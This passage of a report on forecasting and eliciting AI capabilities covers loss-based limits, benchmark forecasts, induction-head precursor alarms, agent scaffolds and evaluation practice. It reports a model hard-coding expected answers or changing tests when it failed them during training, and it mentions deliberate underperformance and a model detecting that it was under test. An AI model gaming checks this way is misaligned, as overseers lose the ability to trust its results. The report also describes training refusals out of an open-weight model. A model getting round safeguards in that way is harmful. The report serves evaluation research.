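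The industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the speed-up of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, when their progress sped up by a similar factor. A developer deciding how large to make a buffer needs to forecast its own next model, and in 2024 the industry's trend would have been a poor guide for Anthropic.

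### The argument over loss in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Each company would commit to stay above certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. As a first step, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had held back from training.

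The usual formula for the loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^L$, so the two carry the same information. With this formula, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 about 47%. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 was at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70.

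Loss is an attractive warning sign because it covers a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning starts and before most tests of dangerous abilities would be informative.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His main reason was that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures:

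| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so their figures can't be compared with each other. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI with practically the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points stronger.

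Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve without any change in their loss. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and it estimates that models gain 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so someone tracking only the loss would have missed roughly half of the progress. The sample is small, and Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading companies' models.

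Changes in the loss have been no easier to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. This change greatly affects forecasts. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. A successor would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks at the new pace, compared with about seventeen months at the old one.

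ECI showed no matching change of pace. Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, and this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly moves. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly by using extra output better before 2026, and mostly through pretraining since.

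In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the loss dropped because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI measured the loss on code and recent models train on more of it. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, since he got much the same answer from code, web pages and other text. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. If gw is right, the fast pace reflects temporary catching up, and a forecaster who extends it for years will badly overestimate progress.

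Kaplan's two other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could make the loss look worse, for instance by changing how they end a pretraining run, and would lose little by it because customers don't pay for a low loss. They could also switch to heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated checks for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, its recent models scored from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

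In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an assessment from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share much of this criticism but still support the proposal, because they would rather have an imperfect limit and improve it later than have none. As an extreme example of gaming the limit, they describe a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Detecting subtler tricks would require expert auditors, who might have to retrain a model to bring out abilities that its developer had obscured. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Companies would also keep discovering better methods while the limit was in place, so abilities could jump if it were lifted.

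Kaplan is right that a limit on loss alone would let through too much. But Pachocki had already listed gains made outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside a general index such as ECI. The two nearly agree on how to detect new abilities. The limit is what creates the incentive to distort the loss, so a company that uses loss only for its own forecasts has no reason to distort it.

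机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.225 and an AECI score of 186.3. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model at the time, had a loss of 0.237 and an AECI score of 179.4. Both measures suggest that a stronger product was coming, but neither shows what new things customers would be able to do with it.

### A forecast from February 2025, checked

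Forecasts of named benchmarks are easier to check. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, working with the evaluator Apollo Research, published some in February 2025. They compared six methods on past data from 38 models. Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The other four first predicted the model's general strength, then used that to predict the score. They measured general strength either by the main factor from observational scaling laws or by Elo ratings, which are based on people's choices between two models' answers. For their published forecasts, the researchers used release date to predict Elo rating and Elo rating to predict benchmark score, largely because the data for leading models were public.

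They made separate forecasts for low elicitation (a simple scaffold) and high elicitation (the best reported scaffolds). For January 2026, they predicted scores of 54% and 87% respectively on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much too low, and the high one was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the best results before the forecast date. The same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's leaderboard with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold. The forecasters had expected good elicitation to add 33 points, but in this comparison it added about 7. Reinforcement learning on software tasks had probably taught models to do much of what elaborate scaffolds used to do.

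Pimpale and colleagues warned that almost all their data came from models whose gains were due to pretraining, and some of them thought the estimates were too conservative. The estimates for Cybench do seem to have been too low. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges when allowed ten attempts at each, already above the high forecast for January. The comparison is loose because allowing ten attempts raises the score.

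They also forecast that, with high elicitation, a model would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. The forecast was close, even though the same curve had been about six points too high in January. The best published scores had hardly moved over the winter and then rose sharply with one model. A smooth forecast can get the date of a milestone nearly right without predicting that most of the remaining gain will come from a single release.

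Apollo Research gave December 2026 as the likely date for AI to match human experts on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is so wide that almost no outcome could contradict the forecast, and a developer could not plan around it.

### From a general forecast to one ability

A company worried about one dangerous ability would like to use a general trend to predict when models will gain it. To do that with ECI, the company would need to know how difficult the ability is on the index's scale. But the method infers difficulty from models' scores. If every model so far has scored zero on a test, any difficulty above a certain level fits the data equally well, and the forecaster can only say that the ability is somewhere beyond today's best model. The same problem arose with Du and colleagues' small models on exam questions.

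Even when the difficulty is known, the forecast date is imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3's score runs from 145.3 to 148.5. At 14 points a year, that range equals nearly twelve weeks of progress. This is uncertainty about a model's current ability, and uncertainty about the future adds to it.

A forecast also depends on the elicitation method used to obtain its underlying scores. Someone who fitted a curve in 2020 to GPT-3's arithmetic scores from plain prompts would have predicted slow improvement in later models, even though GPT-3 could already do much better by writing out its steps.

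To forecast a specific threat, a developer has to divide it into steps, score each one, count rare successes, and fine-tune smaller models where suitable examples exist and are safe to use. General forecasts are more useful for deciding when to do that work. If the loss at the end of pretraining is well below that of any earlier model, the developer knows before post-training begins that results from older models are out of date. An ordinary loss doesn't show that those results still apply, since o3 was more capable than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss.

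## Watching for an ability within a single training run

A low loss at the end of pretraining suggests that a model has become stronger, but it doesn't show which abilities the model has gained. To learn more, researchers can search the checkpoints saved during training for the parts of the model that a particular ability needs. If some of those parts form before the ability appears, that early change, called a precursor, can serve as a warning. Researchers have studied precursors most closely for induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Induction is harmless, but it makes a good test case because researchers know which parts of a model carry it out and in what order those parts form.

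### How a model learns to copy

A model that has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" can predict "sat" if it can find what followed "cat" the first time. Language models look back at earlier text using components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and brings forward information from the tokens with the highest weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers combine to produce induction:

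1. A previous-token head adds to each token some information about the token just before it. The model's record of "sat" now includes the fact that "cat" came first.
2. An induction head in a later layer looks for a record that matches the current token, "cat". It finds "sat" and makes the model more likely to output "sat" next.

The second step depends on the first, so a one-layer model can't perform induction. The rule works for any tokens, even random ones, so testers can measure induction by showing a model a random sequence twice.

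Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, early in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) puts the change at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At that point, the models also became much better at using context. Before the change, their loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 below their loss on the 50th. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.4. An architectural change that shifted when induction heads could form also shifted when the improvement occurred. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

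### Thirty runs and an early sign

A developer who knows the order in which the heads form still needs to know how much warning the first one gives. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured this by training 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with many repeated passages, changing only the random seed between runs. Howe counted induction as present once repetition lowered a model's loss by 2 in two tests in a row. A reduction of 2 makes the typical probability of the right token about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times higher. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

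The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Howe compared the order of the alarms with the order in which the runs gained induction. The rank correlation was 0.977, with a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.995, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point, and every run's lead was between 825 and 1,125 steps.

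Howe also tried an alarm based on training loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. It ranked the runs equally well (again a correlation of 0.977), but its median lead was only 50 steps, and at worst it went off 25 steps late. The falling loss was a sign that the change was already under way. Testing the models' behaviour didn't help either, because although copying improved slightly before the jump, the timing of that improvement had almost no relation to the timing of the jump (a correlation of −0.03).

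The correlation of 0.977 overstates how impressive the forecast is, because the runs didn't differ much. Someone who had seen a few of them could have guessed step 6,500 every time and been wrong by at most 900 steps. Howe's alarm narrowed the range from 1,750 steps to a 300-step interval. Howe set this interval using 15 of the runs, and it was right for all 15 others.

### Runs in which the ability could not form

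An alarm that always goes off would also have caught all 30 runs, so Howe tested for false alarms on 15 runs in which induction never appeared. Ten of these models trained on the same language without any repeated passages, so they had nothing to learn induction from. The other five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

Howe had expected false alarms in the ten runs without repetition and worked out why there were none. In this language, the best guess for the next token depends only on the current one, unless a passage is repeating. Without repetition, a model gains nothing by tracking the token before the current one, so previous-token heads don't form.

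Howe therefore designed a second language to try to set off a false alarm. In this language, the best guess also depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. Howe trained ten more models that could not learn induction, and the alarm went off in all ten.

To fix this, the alarm required both a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying in the same test. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two of the ten runs where induction did form. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the blocked runs of either language. In the trap language, it ranked the ten successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

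Howe calls these false-alarm rates "certified", which is too strong. By the same arithmetic that applies to repeated failures on a test, zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Pooling all 33 blocked runs in the project lowers that limit to about 9%. The trap language matters more than either figure because it shows that an alarm can produce no false alarms until something else in the training data causes a model to develop the precursor.

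### A share of the run instead of a fixed number of steps

Howe next changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch, the amount of text used in each step, made it 2.35 times as long. A rule that always predicted induction 975 steps after the alarm would have failed in these runs. But across 80 runs, the alarm went off at a median of 84.3% of the time it took for induction to appear, which gives

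$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx \frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{0.843} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

An alarm at step 10,000 would point to induction around step 11,900. Howe found this pattern after the fact, so he fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it on new runs. He had tested the earlier rule in the same way, publishing each prediction before starting the runs.

| Runs | What was new | Predicted interval | Runs inside it | False alarms |
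|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of the original 30 | Random seed only | 975 steps after alarm, ± 150 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 blocked runs |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | Same | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | Different artificial language | Same | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | Learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times alarm step | 5 of 5 | None |

The more general rule is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval almost 1,400 steps wide, which is little better than guessing from the spread of the original 30 runs. It is useful mainly when a developer has changed the settings and has no earlier runs for comparison.

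Changes to the training method can also disable an alarm. Howe had already studied 466 runs of grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. An alarm that combined several signals warned a median of 10,400 steps ahead, with no false alarms of the kind Howe was testing for. When Howe altered the training method, the alarm stopped giving useful warning because the new method disturbed the signals that had prevented false alarms. AI companies change their methods with almost every model, so they would have to recheck an alarm each time.

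### Chance, and how early to look

Induction appeared at fairly similar times in Howe's 30 runs, but the timing of other abilities may vary more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of public models with many saved checkpoints. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs of each size using different random seeds. The tasks included repeating a sequence and working out who receives something in a sentence. Models of the same size learned the same task at widely varying times, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. Larger models learned earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task.

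In each case, the ability appeared when several attention heads learned to attend to the right tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that could do a task, copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads, and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had nearly everything else the task required, although an ordinary test would have shown almost no sign of the ability.

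Howe also examined five sets of Pythia checkpoints and found that induction appeared at about 2.1 billion tokens in all of them. The two results are compatible because Howe measured copying in general, at widely spaced checkpoints that could hide small differences in timing, while Baherwani and colleagues mostly scored one specific prompt per task, which is likely to vary more. A company can't use smaller trial runs to predict exactly when an ability will appear in its largest model, so it has to look for the precursor during the large run.

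Monitoring may have to start very early in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three public models that use about a billion weights for each token and found that their induction heads formed within roughly the first 0.3% to 2% of training. One of them, OLMo 1B, had two of its three final induction heads after 10 billion tokens, out of 3,048 billion in all. If Howe's ratio held for this model, the alarm would have come about 1.6 billion tokens earlier, or 0.05% of the run. At the same ratio, an ability that took 2,000 billion tokens to form would give more than 300 billion tokens' warning. The method would therefore give the most warning for abilities that appear late, but nobody has tested it on one.

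The heads that perform induction also change during training. In Xu's three models, the first heads to perform it and those performing it at the end overlapped by only about a third. In one model, the two strongest early heads had lost the pattern almost completely by the end. A developer who tracked only those two would conclude that the model had lost the ability, even though other heads were now performing induction.

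### Abilities that come and go

A model can lose a task it has learned, although Baherwani and colleagues assumed otherwise and their checks supported the assumption. Howe found that the Pythia model with 70 million weights partly lost induction late in training, and much larger models can change back and forth.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues tested hundreds of checkpoints of OLMo3, a public model with 7-billion and 32-billion-weight versions, and more than 40 of Apertus, which has 8-billion and 70-billion-weight versions. One test gives the model three solved arithmetic problems, with the answers 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern answers 4. The larger OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each interval of 20 billion tokens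 was less than 1% of the training up to that point.

Similar swings appeared when models had to choose between a true claim and one that only sounds true, or between the right answer and an intuitive wrong one, but scores on ten ordinary datasets rose smoothly. Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The swings remained when they measured the probability of each answer instead of counting correct ones. A single extra training step hardly changed a checkpoint's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and shallow habits compete for limited room in the network, and that the latest training data determine which the model uses. In a small experiment, they could make the model settle on either one by choosing its training data.

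The model at 2.19 trillion tokens could probably still subtract, since its scores on ordinary maths problems showed no such collapse. A prompt without the misleading sequence would probably have shown this. A tester with only the original prompt and this checkpoint would have concluded that the model couldn't do the subtraction.

Testing only a few checkpoints is therefore risky. Suppose that a prompt brings out an ability at one checkpoint in five, at random. The chance that six checkpoints all miss it is

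$$0.8^6 \approx 26\%$$

With 20 checkpoints, the chance is about 1%. Testing only a few checkpoints can also suggest a false trend. Someone who tested OLMo3 at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens would think the ability had vanished, and someone who tested at 2.17 and 2.21 would think nothing had happened. For a dangerous ability, the highest score from any checkpoint is a safer guide than the latest one. Tests that need little compute should run on many checkpoints with several prompts, because a swing on one dataset is weak evidence of a swing on another. On a test with deliberately reversed labels, results for two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43.

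The swings can also affect the finished model. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training to two OLMo3 checkpoints, an earlier one that did well on their tests and a later one that did badly. After training on maths, the earlier checkpoint did much better on science questions than the later one, and it also beat the model from the end of pretraining. They picked the two checkpoints for their contrast, so the difference between typical checkpoints is probably smaller.

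### Why this doesn't yet work for dangerous abilities

To build an alarm like Howe's for hacking, a developer would need to know which internal changes come before the ability to hack. Nobody knows this for hacking or for most other abilities that worry developers. Xu tracked a more general sign, the variety in an attention head's output. In one head, variety rose at about 0.5 billion training tokens, and induction appeared later, by 6.3 billion. But variety also rises in heads that go on to do something else, so a rise alone can't show which ability is coming.

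A developer would also need runs in which the ability can't form, to count false alarms. Howe considers a library of such runs the most useful thing that large companies could take from his work. To prevent induction, he only had to remove repeated passages from the training data. But hacking draws on ordinary programming knowledge, so removing everything that teaches it would produce a very different model.

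Howe's own models had two layers and ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the public models he checked had at most about a billion weights. The precursor came first in those public models. OLMo-2's checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the previous-token head but no ability to copy, and the next one examined, at 21 billion, had both. This is good evidence that the order holds beyond artificial languages, but it gives little information about the timing.

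All these alarms also apply to pretraining. None of these experiments tested for precursors during reinforcement learning, although many of the strongest models' abilities come from it.

### What developers have caught during training

Companies test checkpoints of their largest models mainly by giving them tasks rather than by looking for precursors. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives one of the fuller accounts. With this model, Anthropic began testing for catastrophic risks throughout training, using six snapshots: an early one with little fine-tuning, two helpful-only versions, two release candidates and the final model. Testing early let staff adapt their tests to the model's new extended reasoning mode before they needed the results.

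Some snapshots did better on weapons tests, and others on hacking or working autonomously. Testing only one snapshot would have understated at least one risk, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score from any version. It also concluded from its recent weapons tests that its next model had a "substantial probability" of needing stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's clearest example comes from reinforcement learning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly failed to write a program that passed its tests, it sometimes wrote one that simply returned the expected answers, or changed the tests. Automated classifiers found this behaviour in training transcripts. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use and usually came after several failed attempts. Anthropic partly corrected it before launch. This was more a propensity than a new capability, but it shows that training transcripts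 can contain behaviour that separate tests don't provoke.

The slowest tests are usually run on only one version of a model. Instead of repeating its trials with human participants on the final Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic checked that the model's automated scores were in the same range as those of the earlier snapshots. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its expert tests and human trials on an earlier helpful-only snapshot and relied on automated scores to show that the released model was comparable. OpenAI tested o1 for dangerous abilities on a near-final checkpoint and applied the results to the release version, because the later changes only improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers. Reusing earlier results is reasonable when the changes are small, but better instruction-following can itself raise a test score. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints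 and release candidates of o3, its next major reasoning model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

Testing several snapshots doesn't help if the tests share a flaw. Anthropic admits that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

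## How much better elicitation raises the scores of real models

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview could have underestimated the model. Testers call the size of such an error the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the score they measured and the score that better elicitation would reach. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible method. But researchers can test the same model twice and change only the method. The difference between the two scores is the minimum size of the gap in the weaker test.

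Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected early comparisons of this kind in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). To compare gains across tests, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced each one. Most of the techniques they reviewed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, so a single technique discovered after a test could have used up most of it. The estimates cover models from 2023 and earlier, though, and newer models respond to different methods.

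### Prompts and examples

Rewriting the prompt takes the least effort of any elicitation method. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model given "What is 2 + 2?" could correctly answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Adding one solved example shows the model which kind of answer the tester wants, so it recovers points lost by misreading the task or by writing the answer in a form the grader rejects. Prompts that ask for intermediate steps raised GPT-3's scores much more, but reasoning models now work in steps without being asked, so testers have less to gain from such prompts.

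Evaluators have difficulty predicting which prompt will work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and found that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It has since standardised its experiments so that its teams can compare results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public bodies that test AI, now includes elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators.

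### Repeated attempts

Trying again helps when a model can do a task but doesn't do it every time. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 85 hacking exercises from InterCode-CTF, a benchmark drawn from a practice site for high-school students. With one attempt at each exercise, the model solved 26. With ten attempts, it solved 43. If GPT-4o had had the same 31% chance on every exercise, ten attempts would have solved nearly all of them:

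$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^{10} \approx 98\%$$

It solved only half the exercises, so its chance of success must have been high on some and close to zero on others. More attempts with the same setup would have helped little on the latter.

Testers also have to pick out the attempt that worked. In a hacking exercise this is easy, because the model either finds a secret string or doesn't. Where no such check exists, testers can have several copies of a model answer the same question and take the most common answer, though this doesn't help if most copies make the same mistake. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on a multiple-choice biology test with gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Adding more votes didn't raise the score.

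*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers a wider range, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, maths, medicine and cybersecurity. Letting models submit more than once raised scores on most of the benchmarks. In some runs the model decided whether to try again, and in others it received minimal feedback on whether its answer was correct. An attacker may or may not get such feedback, so testers should choose the setup that matches the threat they are assessing.

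### Longer work on each task

Evaluators usually cap the tokens a model may use on a task to limit cost, so a model can run out in the middle of a solution that was going well. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with the security firm Irregular that raised these caps. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks, and used software that compresses the record of earlier work so the model can keep track of it. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A run at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

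Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a model's time horizon. AISI estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of 14 hours when given 50 million. The budget grew twentyfold but the horizon grew only sevenfold, so tokens weren't the only thing limiting the models.

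A low token cap can also distort a forecast. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so the gap between low-budget and high-budget scores has widened. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer who extended the low-budget trend would underestimate both the current level of capability and its pace of growth.

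The gains depend on the kind of work. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results by about 25% on software tasks, and raising it to 5 million improved results by about 22% on maths and academic questions. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. It also notes that METR's results may not show continued gains on all software tasks.

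*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) supports the view that gains vary. It uses completed runs on security tasks to estimate what the same models would have scored with less money. A larger budget raised scores on the Cybench hacking challenges, though very unevenly. It brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive security work. The method changes only the budget, but it can only shorten existing runs, so it cannot show what a still larger budget would achieve.

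### A hacking benchmark that models only seemed to fail

Results on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of hacking exercises, show how much testers can miss when several parts of the setup are weak at once. In the 2023 paper that introduced the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 exercises. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 and took this as a sign of low hacking ability. That September, a team using an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 and credited the agent's specially designed interactive tools. In December, Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85 with simple, well-known methods.

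They began with the benchmark's basic agent, which allowed the model ten actions, let it remember only the last five, and cut each result to 500 characters. They gave the model its full history and longer results, and installed software it had tried to use but couldn't find. They also had it write a thought before each action and required a fixed output format so that its commands would run. The final version allowed 30 turns and five attempts per exercise. Before the twelfth turn, o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, wrote a plan for GPT-4o to follow. A more complex agent that explored several branches at once did no better.

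Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of the final agent at a time:

| Change to the final agent | Exercises solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o makes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No enforced output format | 73 |
| The smaller GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

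Apart from the choice of model, the output format mattered most, although it has nothing to do with hacking. No single change lowered the score by more than ten exercises. The remaining parts partly made up for whatever was missing, so a team that forgot one part would hardly notice. The basic agent lacked nearly all of these parts, and GPT-4o solved only 26 exercises on its first attempt when using it.

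The jump from 29% to 95% in the published scores overstates the effect of elicitation, since the tests used different models and different selections of exercises. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 exercises, mostly because they relied on web pages that no longer worked. If those counted as failures, the score would be 81 of 100, only nine points above EnIGMA's. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o in every role. The basic agent then solved 26 exercises and the improved one solved 79. With ten attempts, the basic agent solved 43, so retries alone can't explain the remaining gap of 36.

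Turtayev and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-4o had seen some of the exercises in training and that this had raised its scores. The agent sometimes submitted the answer to a different exercise, and when told to guess without solving the exercises, it got nine right, seven of them apparently easy. But GPT-4o had the same training when it solved only 26 exercises, so this explains the high final score better than it explains the gain.

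Turtayev and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024 and published their paper on 3 December, so customers had the ability for about four months before anyone published a test that showed it. The ability to solve high-school exercises poses little danger by itself, but weak agents had also led to underestimates of ability on a harder benchmark. Turtayev and colleagues report that Google's Project Naptime used a better agent to raise scores on Meta's hacking benchmark from 5% to 100% in one category and from 24% to 76% in another.

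Scaffolds of this kind may add less to current models, since Claude Opus 4.5 gained only about seven points on software bugs. For hacking, AISI's results suggest that the token budget is now a larger source of error.

### Removing refusals and training for harm

A refusal can hide an ability, so the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects refusal or deliberate underperformance rather than inability. Refusals offer little protection in a model that people can download, because anyone with the weights can train them away.

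Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how capable an attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had technical skill, good infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Its scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

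The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all. After training, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues also taught it to use a web browser more effectively and trained it on public, private and synthetic biology questions. They attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the browser. The model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three.

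The model's hacking hardly improved. Training on 264 exercises raised the score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and it had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. Other methods, including training on another model's successful solutions, added at most four percentage points.

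OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below the "High" level in both areas, and the company released gpt-oss. METR (2025) had reviewed the plan for these experiments under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but disclosed neither the numbers nor the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much fine-tuning raised the scores, but not how much higher they would have had to be to stop the release.

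### Revealing an ability or teaching a new one

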